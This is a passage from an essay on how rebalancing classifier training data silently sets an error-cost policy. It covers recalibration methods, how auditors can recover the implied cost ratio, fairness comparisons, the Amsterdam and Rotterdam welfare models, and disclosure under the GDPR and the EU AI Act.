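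The clearest gain in ranking was in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues recommend moving the threshold to reach a desired sensitivity, though they did not test this.

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) compared SMOTE with a threshold tuned on the training data, using two stronger learners, random forests and boosted trees. The tuned threshold scored about 0.04 higher with each learner on the square root of sensitivity times specificity. The paper also describes a 2024 project that built 1,566 models on four health databases and found that random balancing generally did not improve ranking and led to overestimated risks. Intharah and colleagues also examined 71 empirical studies,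 mostly of new ways to rebalance data, none of which reported calibration.

### Two ways to repair the scores

If the engineer deleted negatives at random, the base-rate formula can be run in reverse. Write *s* for the score and β for the share of negatives kept. Then

real probability = β*s* / (1 − *s* + β*s*)

With β = 0.2, the formula converts the middle group's 35.7 percent back to 10 percent. It requires only a record of what fraction of the negatives the engineer kept. *Computational analysis of mRNA expression profiling in the inner ear*, a search for genes involved in deafness, applies this formula to its undersampled classifier.

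The formula removes the effect of the deletion but leaves every other error in the scores, such as the double counting of naive Bayes or the exaggerated scores of AdaBoost. It also assumes that the mix of cases within each class is unchanged, whereas SMOTE's artificial positives change that mix. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on boosted trees after SMOTE, using the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies in ten bands of scores. The formula raised the gap from 0.090 to 0.096. But the gap was already 0.082 before SMOTE, so most of the error came from the boosting, which the formula does not correct.

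The other repair is recalibration. The engineer sets aside real cases at their natural proportions, runs the trained model on them, and fits a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. In Liu's experiment, isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps, reduced the gap to 0.026.

Liu also found that undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 negatives to each positive. Liu attributes the increase to the small number of cases left, about 50, because another balanced sample of the same size gave almost the same result. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of balancing. Balancing alone would raise the score of someone with a real risk of 1.4 percent to 50 percent.

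Either repair also removes the policy unless the engineer changes the cutoff. In the three-group example, the shifted model flags the high group at a cutoff of one half. After correction, the group's score is 40 percent, so the model flags nobody at that cutoff. To keep the cost ratio of five, the engineer has to lower the cutoff to one sixth. In Liu's results, recalibrating after SMOTE changed the labels enough to lower the average F1 from 0.546 to about 0.51 at a cutoff of one half. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

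An engineer who changes the class proportions, corrects the scores and then moves the cutoff is doing threshold moving with two extra steps. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that balancing the classes and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if it improves the model's ranking of cases.

### When recalibration fails

Platt scaling is a popular form of recalibration. It fits a logistic regression with the model's score as its only feature:

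log odds of a positive = *a* + *b* × score

John Platt designed Platt scaling for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) proves that the method cannot fully correct the probabilities of a model that has learned its undersampled data perfectly. For such a model, the true log odds equal the log odds of the score plus log β. Platt scaling assumes that the true log odds are a linear function of the score itself, but the log odds of a score curve steeply upwards as the score approaches one.

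The error is largest for the people at highest risk. With β = 0.2, someone with a score of 99 percent has a real probability of 95 percent, but a Platt line that fits the middle and high groups in the example exactly would give this person 64 percent.

Platt scaling works if the model pulls its scores towards one half along a particular S-shaped curve, because the curve that Platt scaling fits then cancels the model's. According to Phelps and colleagues, random forests and boosted trees tend to err in this direction, so Platt scaling may suit them. For other models, they recommend using the log odds of the score as the feature, and fitting a curve if a straight line doesn't match the data.

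They compared the repairs on simulated data, where they knew each case's real probability. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points, for a base rate of 11 percent and 100,000 cases for recalibration:

| Repair | Model is perfect on its training data | Model pulls scores towards one half | Model pushes scores towards 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
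| Base-rate formula | 0 | 5.07 | 12.11 |
| Platt scaling | 0.88 | 0.17 | 2.48 |
| Platt scaling on log odds | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Platt scaling on log odds, flexible curve | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The base-rate formula works perfectly when the model is perfect, but it is the worst choice for the other two models. The flexible curve is always close to the best choice here, but it requires many positive cases. With a base rate of 0.2 percent and the same 100,000 cases, its error was more than twice that of the straight line on log odds when the model was perfect.

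Phelps and colleagues also trained a small neural network on forest data, keeping a tenth of the negatives. The log-odds versions gave the best probabilities, followed by the base-rate formula and then ordinary Platt scaling. They kept the same recommendation in the 2025 journal version.

Carriero and colleagues report that recalibration often failed to fix their balanced models. Their method added the same amount to every patient's predicted log odds, which set every calibration intercept to zero but could not change the calibration slope. With 2 percent positives, the median slope for XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, was 0.84 without balancing and 0.22 after SMOTE. At a slope of 0.22, two patients whose predicted odds differ by a factor of 100, both before and after recalibration, have actual odds that differ by a factor of less than three.

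A method that also estimates the slope, such as Platt scaling on log odds, could have brought the predictions closer together, so these results show the limits of one simple repair rather than of recalibration in general. Even a more flexible method may not fully correct the predictions. *Hip fracture risk prediction in older adults* trained forests on samples with 30 controls to each fracture and recalibrated them on data at the original proportions. The slope for five-year risk improved from 0.28 to 0.72 and the ranking stayed the same, but the predictions were still too far apart.

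### When the base rate moves after deployment

A change in the base rate after training acts like a change of policy, as in the earlier example where the rate rose from 10 to 20 percent. After that rise, the middle group's real risk is 20 percent, above the threshold of one sixth, but its score is still 35.7 percent, so the classifier doesn't flag it. Among 1,000 new people, this group contains 60 positives and 240 negatives. At a cost ratio of five to one, missing the positives costs 300 units, while flagging everyone in the group would cost 240.

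Correcting the scores with the old formula doesn't help, because it gives the middle group a risk of 10 percent, half the real figure. Retraining doesn't necessarily help either. If the engineer's program automatically balances the classes each time, the implied cost ratio falls from 9:1 to 4:1, so training puts less weight on misses just as positives become more common.

Someone who knew the new base rate could correct every score with the base-rate formula. The difficulty is that outcomes may take years to arrive. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave a way to estimate the new rate from the scores of unlabelled cases:

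1. Start with the base rate that the scores assume.
2. Use the formula to convert every new case's score to the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the converted scores and take the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the corrected scores of 5, 10 and 40 percent assume a base rate of 10 percent. More of the new people fall into the high group, so their average score is 11.2 percent. Converting the scores to that base rate raises them a little, and the next average is 12.3 percent. The estimate passes 19 percent in the fifteenth round and settles at 20 percent. It converges slowly because the classes' scores overlap so much that one person's score is weak evidence of their class.

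The procedure works only if the mix of cases within each class stays the same, as it does in the epidemic that Fawcett and Flach described but not in the case of the golfer. It also needs calibrated scores and the base rate they assume, which prior shifting makes easy to get wrong. The raw scores of 20.8, 35.7 and 76.9 percent assume the training prior of 35.7 percent. If the engineer forgets this and enters 10 percent, even the low group looks more typical of positives than of negatives, and the estimate rises to 100 percent.

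### When a wrong probability does no harm

If a program outputs only a label, and nobody sees or stores the score, the inflation doesn't matter as long as the base rate stays the same, because the shifted model flags the same people as a calibrated model with a threshold of one sixth. An agency that fills a fixed number of places from the top of a list doesn't need calibrated scores either, because it uses only their order. Philadelphia's probation department came close to using only the label, since its leaders told staff to follow the forecast category.

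The defence fails once staff see the number and judge it for themselves. A doctor who refers patients with a risk above 30 percent has chosen a cost ratio of 2.3 to one. If the score comes from one of the balanced ovarian models, which multiplied the odds by about 4.2, the doctor will refer everyone whose actual risk is above 9 percent. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the effect with net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives weighted by the odds at the threshold. At thresholds of 30 percent or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so using them was worse than referring nobody. This result assumes that doctors treat the scores as actual risks, so it wouldn't apply to a hospital that used the balanced models only with a cutoff of one half.

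A confidence rating expressed in words can mislead in the same way as a numerical probability. Pennsylvania's parole board received each forecast with a rating of how consistently the forest's trees had voted. If a forest's training samples contain extra violent cases for policy reasons, more of its trees will predict violence, and a board member may mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

Combining a score with other evidence can make the error more serious. Suppose a patient with a real risk of 20 percent then tests positive on a further test, and a positive result is four times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. The real risk is now 50 percent. A doctor who starts from the inflated score of 55.6 percent will arrive at 83 percent, and may order an operation that a risk of 50 percent doesn't justify.

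Reusing a score for another decision causes similar trouble. In Elkan's card-fraud example, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud is above 40 percent. A payment with a true fraud probability of 20 percent should go through, but the shifted model scores it at 55.6 percent, so a bank using that score will refuse it. A manager who adds up the scores to plan staffing will prepare for 309 cases instead of 100. Anyone storing these scores should therefore keep the corrected probability next to the label, or at least the share of negatives that the engineer kept.

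## Can an auditor find the policy afterwards?

Suppose nobody kept a record of how many negatives the engineer deleted. Two years later, an auditor wants to know how many false positives the agency was prepared to accept for each miss it avoided. The evidence depends on where the engineer put the policy. Here is what three classifiers with the same cost ratio of five would leave behind:

| Method | Deployed system | Training code | Data-preparation script |
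|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | Cut-off of 0.167 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss weight | Cut-off of 0.5 | Weight of 5 on positives | Nothing |
| Prior shifting | Cut-off of 0.5 | Nothing | Keep 180 of 900 negatives |

The threshold is the hardest to lose, because the deployed system can't label anyone without it but can run without the weight or the script. If the agency discards the script, a classifier trained on shifted class proportions has a neutral-looking cut-off of one half, or a majority vote if it is a forest.

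Even a visible threshold may mislead. In 2023 Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its documentation, gives the model's threshold as 0.56. At face value, that implies a cost ratio of 0.79, with a miss slightly less serious than a false positive. But more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. If those figures were 50 and 7 percent, the base-rate formula would convert a score of 0.56 into a real probability of 8.7 percent, and the implied cost ratio would be about ten to one, with a miss far more serious than a false positive.

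This estimate is rough because the training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and people under investigation are not a random sample of either class. The right base rate is also uncertain. A council representing welfare recipients told the city that about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, which would make the ratio 25 to one. Either way, the city seems to have taken its proportions from the cases it happened to have on file.

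### Policies nobody chose

Balancing the classes can also set a policy by accident. At a base rate *b*, equal class sizes imply a cost ratio of (1 − *b*)/*b*. The ratio is 4 to 1 at a base rate of 20 percent, 99 to 1 at 1 percent and 999 to 1 at 0.1 percent. In Philadelphia's homicide data, it would have been 92 to 1, but officials had asked for 10 to 1.

When 1 percent of cases are positive, the "balanced" option in scikit-learn's *compute_class_weight* produces the same 99 to 1 ratio by giving each positive case 99 times the weight of each negative one. An auditor who finds "balanced" in the training code still needs the class counts from the day of training to work out the ratio, because it changes with the base rate.

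Keeping a default of equal weights is also a value judgement, as Russell argues in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020). Minitab's defaults are equal priors and equal costs of 1, so a user who checks only the cost table sees a one-to-one policy, even when one class is rarer and the equal priors give its errors more weight. In Minitab's example cost table, misclassifying a potential customer costs ten times as much as misclassifying an uninterested one. If 10 percent of people are potential customers, the equal priors multiply that ratio by nine, making the full policy 90 to 1.

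Programs that build models automatically make the policy harder to find, because the user may not know whether the program weighted or resampled the classes. Dataiku's *Prediction settings* says that the class-weights strategy is "selected by default" for classification. In *Weighting method documented in ML Model Results?*, a user named Marlan could not tell from the results summary whether a model had used weights, and a Dataiku employee replied that there was no fully explicit reminder. Driverless AI switches on its resampling algorithms if it detects imbalanced classes, but may leave them out of the final model. *Imbalanced modeling in Driverless AI* adds that these algorithms have not generally improved performance, and that they combine models trained at different balancing ratios, so there may be no single training prior to find. Microsoft's *What is Imbalanced Data?* describes a better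 arrangement, in which the program also selects automatically whether to weight the classes but then notifies the user.

An auditor can't determine the policy from class counts alone, either. Databricks' *Data preparation for classification* gives an example with 95 cases in one class and five in the other. The program cuts the 95 to 70, then gives each remaining case a weight of about 1.36, so the class keeps its original total weight. An auditor who sees only the 70 and the five would wrongly infer that the policy had changed. In Minitab's *Specify the class weights for Fit Model and Discover Key Predictors*, class weights change the model but not the reported counts, so an auditor who sees only the counts could miss a real change of policy.

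### Reading the ratio from outcomes

An auditor can do without the script and the code if the system's scores and enough real outcomes are available. The method relies on the fact that flagging and not flagging have equal expected costs for someone exactly on the boundary:

1. Take cases with known outcomes, at the real base rate, that the engineer did not use for training.
2. Run them through the system and pick out those whose scores are close to the cut-off. In a forest, these are the people who split the trees' votes about evenly.
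3. Find *p*, the share of these borderline cases that turned out positive.
4. Calculate (1 − *p*)/*p*, the implied cost ratio.

Suppose 300 people have scores close to one half, and 50 of them are positive. Then *p* is 1/6 and the cost ratio is five. If the engineer had not shifted the prior and the classifier were well calibrated, about 150 of the 300 would have been positive, giving a ratio of one.

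The number of borderline cases limits the precision. The table gives approximate 95 percent intervals for the same *p* with three sample sizes:

| Borderline cases | Positives | Interval for *p* | Interval for the cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 7% to 34% | 2.0 to 13 |
| 300 | 50 | 13% to 21% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 15% to 18% | 4.5 to 5.5 |

With 30 cases, the auditor can say little more than that the agency treated misses as the worse error. Estimating an extreme policy takes far more data. If 3 of 300 borderline cases are positive, the estimate is 99 to 1, but the interval runs from about 34 to 1 to about 290 to 1.

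Widening the band brings in more cases but also people further from the boundary. In the example, scores between 40 and 60 percent correspond to real probabilities between 12 and 23 percent. More people usually fall at the low end of such a band, which pulls *p* down and makes the policy look more extreme than it is. An auditor can avoid this by fitting a recalibration curve to all the cases and reading off the real probability at the cut-off. The estimate then uses every case but depends on the curve having the right shape.

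If a system gives only labels, an auditor can still use a confusion table to set limits on the implied cost ratio of false negatives to false positives. As long as the classifier ranks people sensibly by risk, someone on the boundary has a lower risk than the average flagged person and a higher risk than the average unflagged one. In the test of Philadelphia's homicide forest, 6.3 percent of flagged people and 0.64 percent of unflagged people were positive, so the implied cost ratio was between about 15 and 155. The forest breaks even with flagging nobody at the lower limit and with flagging everybody at the upper one. The officials' ratio of ten to one is outside this range, which an auditor can calculate without the forest's sample sizes, which the researchers did not print.

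These methods recover the policy in effect, which may differ from the one the engineer intended. A large neural network trained with a weight of 99 may show a ratio near one, because the weight's effect faded during training. The result also depends on the population the cases came from. If the base rate has doubled since training, the auditor will find about half the original ratio.

### When the outcomes are missing or belong to the wrong population

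Agencies often act on their forecasts, which can hide the outcome. If a court detains everyone the classifier flags, nobody learns which of them would have committed a crime after release. The auditor can then use only the people just below the cut-off. Suppose that 150 of the 300 borderline people are in custody, and 21 of the 150 who went free committed an offence. The auditor would estimate *p* at 14 percent and the ratio at about six instead of five. The bias is small in a narrow band, but it grows if the auditor has to widen the band to find enough cases. Supervision that prevents crimes biases the estimate in the same direction, because fewer of the flagged people go on to offend.

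In welfare investigations, by contrast, outcomes are usually missing for people who weren't flagged, because an agency finds wrongdoing mainly where it looks. When Amsterdam first tried its model on recent applications, experts rechecked the ones it had flagged. If an auditor uses only cases above the cut-off, *p* will be too high and the policy will look milder than it is.

Pooling different groups can hide a policy altogether. In the earlier example of uneven deletion, the borderline probability was 9 percent in one district and 23 percent in the other. If each district supplies half of the borderline cases, the pooled *p* is 16 percent and the auditor reports a ratio of 5.2, which is close to the planned 5, but the districts' true ratios are 10 and 3.3. Checking each group separately reveals the difference but leaves fewer borderline cases for each estimate.

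The worst case is when the auditor receives only the resampled data. About half of the borderline cases in those data will be positive, whatever the engineer's policy was, because the learner put its boundary where the resampled data are evenly split. The auditor will therefore calculate a cost ratio of one, and checking more cases won't change that. To correct the ratio, the auditor has to multiply it by the change in the class odds, which requires knowing either the share of negatives that the engineer kept or the real base rate.

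Amsterdam's figures show how much the ratio of false positives to misses depends on the population. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants and 25.9 percent of those not worth investigating. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 53 percent were not worth investigating and 47 percent were, so the table must describe something like the training data. In it, the model made about one false positive for every two misses. With the same two error rates and a base rate of 7 percent, it would make six false positives for every miss. In the live pilot, false positives rose sharply relative to misses. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, and connects this with the difference between the two populations.

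### One policy, two groups

Changing the proportions of the outcomes also changes the proportions of any groups that differ in their base rates. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to two groups of 500, and their real risks are again 5, 10 and 40 percent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with risks of 5%, 10% and 40% | 240, 180, 80 | 360, 120, 20 |
| Positives | 62 | 38 |
| False positives at a cost ratio of five | 48 | 12 |
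| False negatives at a cost ratio of five | 30 | 30 |
| Error ratio | 1.6 | 0.4 |

When the engineer deletes four fifths of the negatives, about 150 people from group A and 130 from group B remain, so group A's share rises from 50 to 53 percent. With a more extreme policy, it would approach 62 percent, group A's share of the positives. Random deletion within each class is enough to cause this shift, though an auditor who counts groups in the prepared data might suspect that the engineer selected people by group. The deletion multiplies everyone's odds by five, so in theory it treats people with the same risk alike. In practice, the learner has fewer cases from group B and may make more mistakes there.

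The policy flags exactly the people with a risk of 40 percent in each group. The error ratios differ by a factor of four because Group A has more of these people.

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, define "treatment equality" as having the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. They call this number the cost ratio, and say that if it differs between men and women, the algorithm is treating the two differently. The example shows why that doesn't follow. Seed found the same confusion in the Philadelphia study. Unequal error ratios aren't evidence of unequal policies, though they may still matter to people who care how mistakes fall on different groups.

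To equalise the error ratios by raising group B's to 1.6, the agency would have to flag about 34 more people from group B, each with a risk of 10 percent. This would find three or four more positives and add about 31 false positives. The agency would flag none of the 180 people in group A with the same risk. To set this policy through class proportions, the engineer would keep a fifth of group A's negatives but only about a ninth of group B's, which puts people with a 10 percent risk on the boundary in group B. The learner must also be able to tell the groups apart, or the engineer must train a separate model for each.

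Berk and colleagues trained separate forests in an example about whether a magistrate should release people after an arrest. Their data covered 13,396 black and 6,604 white offenders, of whom 11 and 6 percent were later arrested for a violent crime. They first tuned the forest for white offenders. They then adjusted the class proportions in the other forest's samples until its forecasts of no violent arrest were about equally reliable, at 93 percent against 94. Other measures moved far apart:

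| | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives missed | 49% | 93% |
| Share of negatives wrongly flagged | 24% | 2% |
| False positives per false negative | 4.2 | 0.32 |

The rates in the published confusion tables imply a cost ratio between about 4 and 13 for black offenders, and between about 4 and 16 for white offenders. Both forests could therefore have the same policy, one that counts a false negative as several times worse than a false positive. The tables don't support Berk and colleagues' interpretation of the last row, that the forest for black offenders works to avoid false negatives and the one for white offenders works to avoid false positives. To find out whether the policies differ, an auditor would need the outcomes of borderline cases in each group, or the sample sizes, which the article doesn't give.

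Someone who wants a different policy for each group can hide this well in the training data. Berk and colleagues describe weighting cases so that every group has the same base rate, and warn that this reduces accuracy and weighs errors differently by group. In the two-group example, weighting both groups to a 10 percent base rate on top of a five-to-one policy would give group A a cost ratio of 3.9 and group B a ratio of 6.8. The classifier would then flag a person from group B with a 15 percent risk, but not a person from group A with an 18 percent risk.

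Amsterdam did something similar after its first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others. Its team gave more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and did the reverse for applicants who were not worth investigating. On the recent applications, the model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the gap between parents and other applicants widened, and in the pilot the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

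Nationality was not among the model's 15 features, so the weights could affect applicants only through features correlated with nationality, such as their previous benefits or number of addresses. This may be why the change affected parents as well. Because nationality was not a feature, an auditor who inspected the finished model's features and threshold would also find no mention of it.

### What the Rotterdam auditors could see

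Rotterdam used a boosted-tree model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe auditing the model with unusually good access. After nearly two years of requests, they had the source code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data, but sent a file of charts that accidentally contained the individual records. The file did not include the labels showing who had committed fraud.

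Even so, the auditors could not have counted the classes in those records. They knew from internal documents that about half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. The odds of having broken the rules were therefore about 3.8 times as high in the training data. That would be the implied cost ratio if the city had used a threshold of one half and the training cases had been random samples of each class.

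Neither condition held. The city ranked people by score and usually investigated the top 10 percent, so inflating everyone's odds equally would not have changed who was chosen. The training cases also came partly from anonymous tips and from investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood, and correcting the overall class proportions cannot fix that skew. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

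An auditor with the records and the model, but no labels or documents, could have made a reasonable guess at the missing class share from the model's scores. A boosted model trained to predict probabilities usually has an average score on its training data close to the share of positives in that data. When the auditors changed everyone's age in the data and recalculated the scores, the averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, which fits a training set with about half positives.

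Braun and colleagues had only the training population, which also affected what their audit could measure. They took the top tenth of training scores as their high-risk threshold, although real recipients tended to score lower. When they gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, 26 percent exceeded this threshold, and nearly 50 percent exceeded an estimate of the real, lower threshold. They report that the direction of their findings was similar at other thresholds.

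The auditors could not recover the city's cost ratio, but they published enough to suggest a lower limit. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection. If that means that about 32 percent of the selected people had broken the rules, the lowest-risk person selected had a risk of at most 32 percent. Investigating that person makes sense only if a miss is at least about twice as bad as a false positive. The true ratio could be much higher, since a limit on the number of investigations may have kept the city from selecting more people. The city's random sample, with scores and outcomes, would have allowed a proper estimate, but the auditors did not know which people were in it.

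### Would documentation be enough?

A defender of prior shifting can reply that an agency can also keep a threshold or a loss weight secret. On this view, the problem is poor records, and a sentence giving the class proportions would make prior shifting as easy to audit as the other two methods.

The class shares in Amsterdam and Rotterdam came to light because someone had written them down. Without a record, how easily an auditor can find the policy depends on the method used to set it. A secret threshold still exists in the running system, and an inspector with access can look it up. If the class proportions used in training are lost, they have to be estimated from outcomes, which may take years to collect.

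Existing documentation also tends to leave out the numbers an auditor would need to find the policy. Amsterdam put Smart Check on the Algorithm Register, a public register intended to explain government algorithms. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the data sources, the impact assessments and the staff who check each result, but it gives no threshold or class proportions and doesn't mention the weights by nationality. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot. It still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, although the pilot found hardly any difference.

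Agencies commission validation reports to check their risk tools, but in the cases Russell describes, these reports don't reveal the policy either. One on a youth assessment in Hennepin County, Minnesota, does not mention false positives or false negatives. Another, from New York State, gives the area under the ROC curve, which can stay the same when the policy changes completely.

A complete record can still be wrong about the policy in effect. Before October 2012, a user of rpart could have accurately documented a loss matrix while the program chose its splits for the opposite policy. An agency therefore needs to keep evidence that an auditor can test, as well as documentation. For prior shifting, it needs the class counts before and after sampling, broken down by group, along with any weights and the cut-off. It also needs a random sample of real cases with their scores and, once known,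 their outcomes. Rotterdam was already investigating a random sample of its recipients, so the extra work would have been to mark those cases and keep them out of the training data.

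## What are the people classified told, and what must be disclosed?

Suppose Dana, one of the fifty look-alikes from the earlier example, is on probation and has a real risk of 20 percent. The classifier flags her only because the engineer deleted four fifths of the negatives to set a cost ratio of five. The same is true of everyone it flags whose real risk is below 50 percent. If Dana asks why she was flagged, the department can give her several true explanations that leave out this reason.

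### What the usual explanations reveal

The department might list the features that raised her score. Suppose the classifier is naive Bayes and uses only past arrests and age. It adds up contributions to the log odds, and flags anyone whose total is above zero:

| | Trained on natural proportions | Trained on shifted proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, the same for everyone | −2.20 | −0.59 |
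| Dana's past arrests | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Dana's age | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Total | −1.39 | +0.22 |
| Score | 20% | 55.6% |
| Result | Not flagged | Flagged |

Dana's features contribute the same amounts in both columns. Only the starting value differs, and a list of important features normally omits it. In a forest, the contributions may also change, but the list still describes only the model as trained.

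A counterfactual explanation gives a change in someone's data that would have changed the result. If one arrest fewer would cut the contribution of Dana's arrests from 0.50 to 0.20, her total would be −0.08, and the department could truthfully tell her that it would not have flagged her with one arrest fewer. It also would not have flagged her, with the same arrests, at any cost ratio below four. But the usual methods for finding counterfactuals never produce this second explanation, because they vary the person's data and hold the model fixed.

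Overall accuracy helps even less, because it averages over everyone. A classifier can be right about 90 percent of all cases and still be wrong about 40 of the 50 people with Dana's features. The raw score of 55.6 percent would mislead her into thinking that she will probably offend.

A sufficient notice could be short:

> About 20 in 100 people with a record like yours commit an offence within two years. We flag everyone whose risk is above about 17 in 100, because the department has decided that missing one person who offends is as bad as wrongly flagging five who don't. If we counted both mistakes equally, we would not have flagged you.

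The department has to correct the score for the deleted cases before it can write the first sentence. The last sentence depends on the person. Someone with a real risk of 60 percent, for example, should be told that the department would have flagged them under equal costs too. An agency that fills a fixed number of places from the top of a list should state the number of places instead of a ratio.

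Dana learns from the notice that a policy determined the outcome of her case, so she can ask who chose the policy and whether they chose it for this purpose. The notice doesn't give her a way to correct an error in her file, because there may be no error.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that information must include. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her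 credit was very good. It declined to explain further, citing trade secrets.

The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency had to explain them concisely and intelligibly, so sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough.

A cost ratio looks like one of these principles. The main purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision, and Dana can't contest a ratio that nobody has told her about. The court also said that the agency would have to explain any difference between the Austrian customer's actual result and the one she had received. Dana would be in a similar position if someone told her that her risk was 20 percent and flagged her anyway, since only the ratio would explain the flag.

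But the judgment also gives an organisation good grounds to leave the ratio out. The court wanted people to understand which of their personal data the organisation had used, and it suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, so the sentence about one arrest fewer might satisfy the law. A person who uses the right probably won't learn the ratio unless they already know enough to ask for it. They are even less likely to learn the class proportions, which describe other people's data.

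An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a much longer list of disclosures, including the customer's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the calculation. Even these disclosures would not have revealed a policy set through class proportions, because the formula describes the finished model and nobody can recover the class ratio from a list of scores without knowing the outcomes.

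According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, an organisation that claims information is a trade secret must still hand it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. A member state may not make a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

A more serious limit is that the right covers only decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the organisation receiving the score draws strongly on it. But an agency whose staff really examine each case, as Amsterdam's were supposed to, can still argue that it doesn't owe that explanation.

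### The AI Act and its new dates

The *EU AI Act* of 2024 regulates training data directly. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for assessing creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, or the risk that someone will commit a crime.

Article 10 of the Act requires a provider, the organisation that develops a system, to manage its data preparation and to use training data that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If a provider trains on 100 positives and 180 negatives when the population has nine negatives to each positive, a regulator could reasonably ask why. In answering, the provider would reveal the class proportions and the cost ratio. A provider that set the same policy with a threshold would not face this question, because it would train on data with the natural proportions.

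The Act also requires providers to write technical documentation covering, among other things, the main classification choices, what the system is designed to optimise, and how they obtained and selected the training data. A careful provider would state the cost ratio here, but the Act doesn't list it by name. With prior shifting, a provider could write that the system optimises accuracy, which is literally true of the learner.

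The Act's definition of training data leaves another gap. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, defines it as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". Under this definition, a provider that reports only the 280 cases left after deletion has described its training data accurately. A reader also needs to know that there were originally 900 negatives to see that the provider changed anything.

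Dana would not receive the documentation in any case, because providers write it for regulators. She could use Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. It doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it reaches further than the GDPR. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". If the classifier flagged someone only because of the ratio, the ratio is surely a main element. But an official could read the phrase as meaning Dana's arrests and age, and an organisation that bought the system may not know the ratio.

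Few people can rely on any of these rules yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates. The rules on data governance and technical documentation now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as benefits, credit and policing. The regulation attributes the change to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

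Article 86 has not been postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lawyer could argue that the right it grants already exists because the Act's annex lists the systems covered, but the opposite reading seems at least as strong.

If an organisation puts a system into service before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that starts using a welfare model in 2027 could therefore wait three years. It is unclear whether retraining the model at a new cost ratio would count as a significant change.

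The European Union made access easier for national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, which can request a system's documentation through the authority that supervises it. Such a body could look for the ratio on behalf of many people like Dana, if someone had written it down.

### Police data and public registers in Britain

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would have helped a suspect in Durham. When British police process data to prevent or investigate crime, they follow Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It entitles people to see their own data and learn why the police hold it, who has received it and how long the police will keep it. But unlike the GDPR's, its right of access doesn't explicitly include the logic of an automated decision, and a force can withhold information if disclosing it would prejudice an investigation. The Act's separate safeguards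 for decisions made without meaningful human involvement don't apply when a custody officer treats a forecast as advice.

The government also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools for publication. The standard is compulsory for central government departments and voluntary for police forces. It covers a model's performance and the data behind it, but has no separate field for the relative cost of errors. A force could add this ratio, but if it did not, a reader of the record would not know it was missing.

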